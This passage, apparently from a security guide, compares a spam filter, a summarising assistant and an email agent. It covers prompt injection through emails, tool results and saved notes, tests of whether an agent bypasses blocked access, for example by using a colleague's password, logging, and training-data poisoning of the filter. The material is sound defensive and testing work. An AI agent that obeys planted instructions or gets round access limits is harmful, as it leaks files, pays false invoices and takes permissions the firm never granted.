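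| Summarising assistant | Any text the model reads, including hidden text and old mail it retrieves | An employee pays a criminal, or the display leaks private text | Plain-text display; the real sender's address beside each summary; retrieval limited to what the employee may read | Plant instructions in emails, and let the testers adapt after each failure | Remove the email from the mailbox; warn everyone who read the summary |
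| Mail agent | The same text, plus tool descriptions, tool results and saved notes | The agent sends out private files, pays a false invoice or breaks into another system | A narrow account of its own; sandbox and proxy; approval for new recipients and changed bank details; complete logs | Plant instructions and check what the tools did; set tasks whose proper route is blocked | Halt it and cut its network access; revoke credentials; delete false notes; tell anyone affected |

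Nearly everything in the assistant's row also applies to the mail agent, because both use a language model to read the same mail. The filter's row doesn't apply in the same way, because an agent's model normally isn't retrained on the firm's correspondence. But the agent's saved notes play a similar role to retraining, because they let one email affect later work.

The filter also gives the other two systems some protection, since they may never read a message that goes to junk. But it estimates whether a message is spam, and a polite invoice with one hidden sentence may not look like spam. The firm should expect the filter to reduce the number of attacks and plan for some to get past it.

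Two of the agent's tests detect different failures. The first uses planted instructions to check whether an outsider can take control of the agent. The second gives it a blocked task, such as a request for figures in a folder it can't open, to check whether it reports the problem or looks for another way in. A firm that ran only the first test could pass an agent that ignores outsiders' instructions but uses a colleague's password without permission. The firm should run the second test in a copy of its systems, with fake credentials, because several of the incidents of 2026 began as tests that had access to the real internet.

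An agent's logs need to include everything the model received as well as everything the agent did. Without a record of those inputs, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an email caused an action or the agent took it unprompted. The investigator then may not know whether to look for an attacker or change the agent's permissions.

### What happens when a firm picks the wrong category

Suppose the firm's security team has years of experience with spam filters and treats the mail agent as another spam filter. The team tests the agent on 1,000 past emails and approves it because it handles 990 of them correctly.

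None of the 1,000 emails contained a hidden instruction, so the test didn't cover prompt injection. The team also hasn't checked the shared drive, the saved notes or the tools, because a filter has no equivalent of them.

The accuracy figure is also misleading because it doesn't show how much each mistake costs. A filter makes two kinds of mistake, and the firm roughly estimates the cost of each when it sets the threshold. If a misfiled message costs £20 on average, ten mistakes cost about £200. The cost of an agent's mistakes has no such limit. If nine of them cost £20 each and the tenth gives away the supplier list, costing £40,000, the total is £40,180 at the same accuracy. For the agent, the firm therefore needs to know what the worst mistakes are as well as how many it makes.

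The opposite error is to require the full set of agent controls for the spam filter, which wastes money and can leave the filter less secure. Suppose an employee must approve every decision. At 4,000 messages a day and ten seconds each, this takes about 11 hours of work a day, more than deleting the spam by hand without a filter. The firm also pays for a sandbox to stop the filter from contacting strangers, although it has no means of doing so, and for a system to record its reasoning, although the filter only computes a sum of weights.

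A few of the agent controls are still useful for the filter. For instance, the program that retrains it should have its own account with narrow permissions. But an emergency stop works badly for the filter. Halting the mail agent delays some replies, whereas halting the filter forces the mail server to deliver all the spam or hold all the mail, so the firm needs an earlier version of the model ready to take over. While the team is busy with sandboxes and approvals, nobody is checking the messages the filter learns from, so a spammer can keep teaching it that "agenda" and "minutes" are signs of junk.
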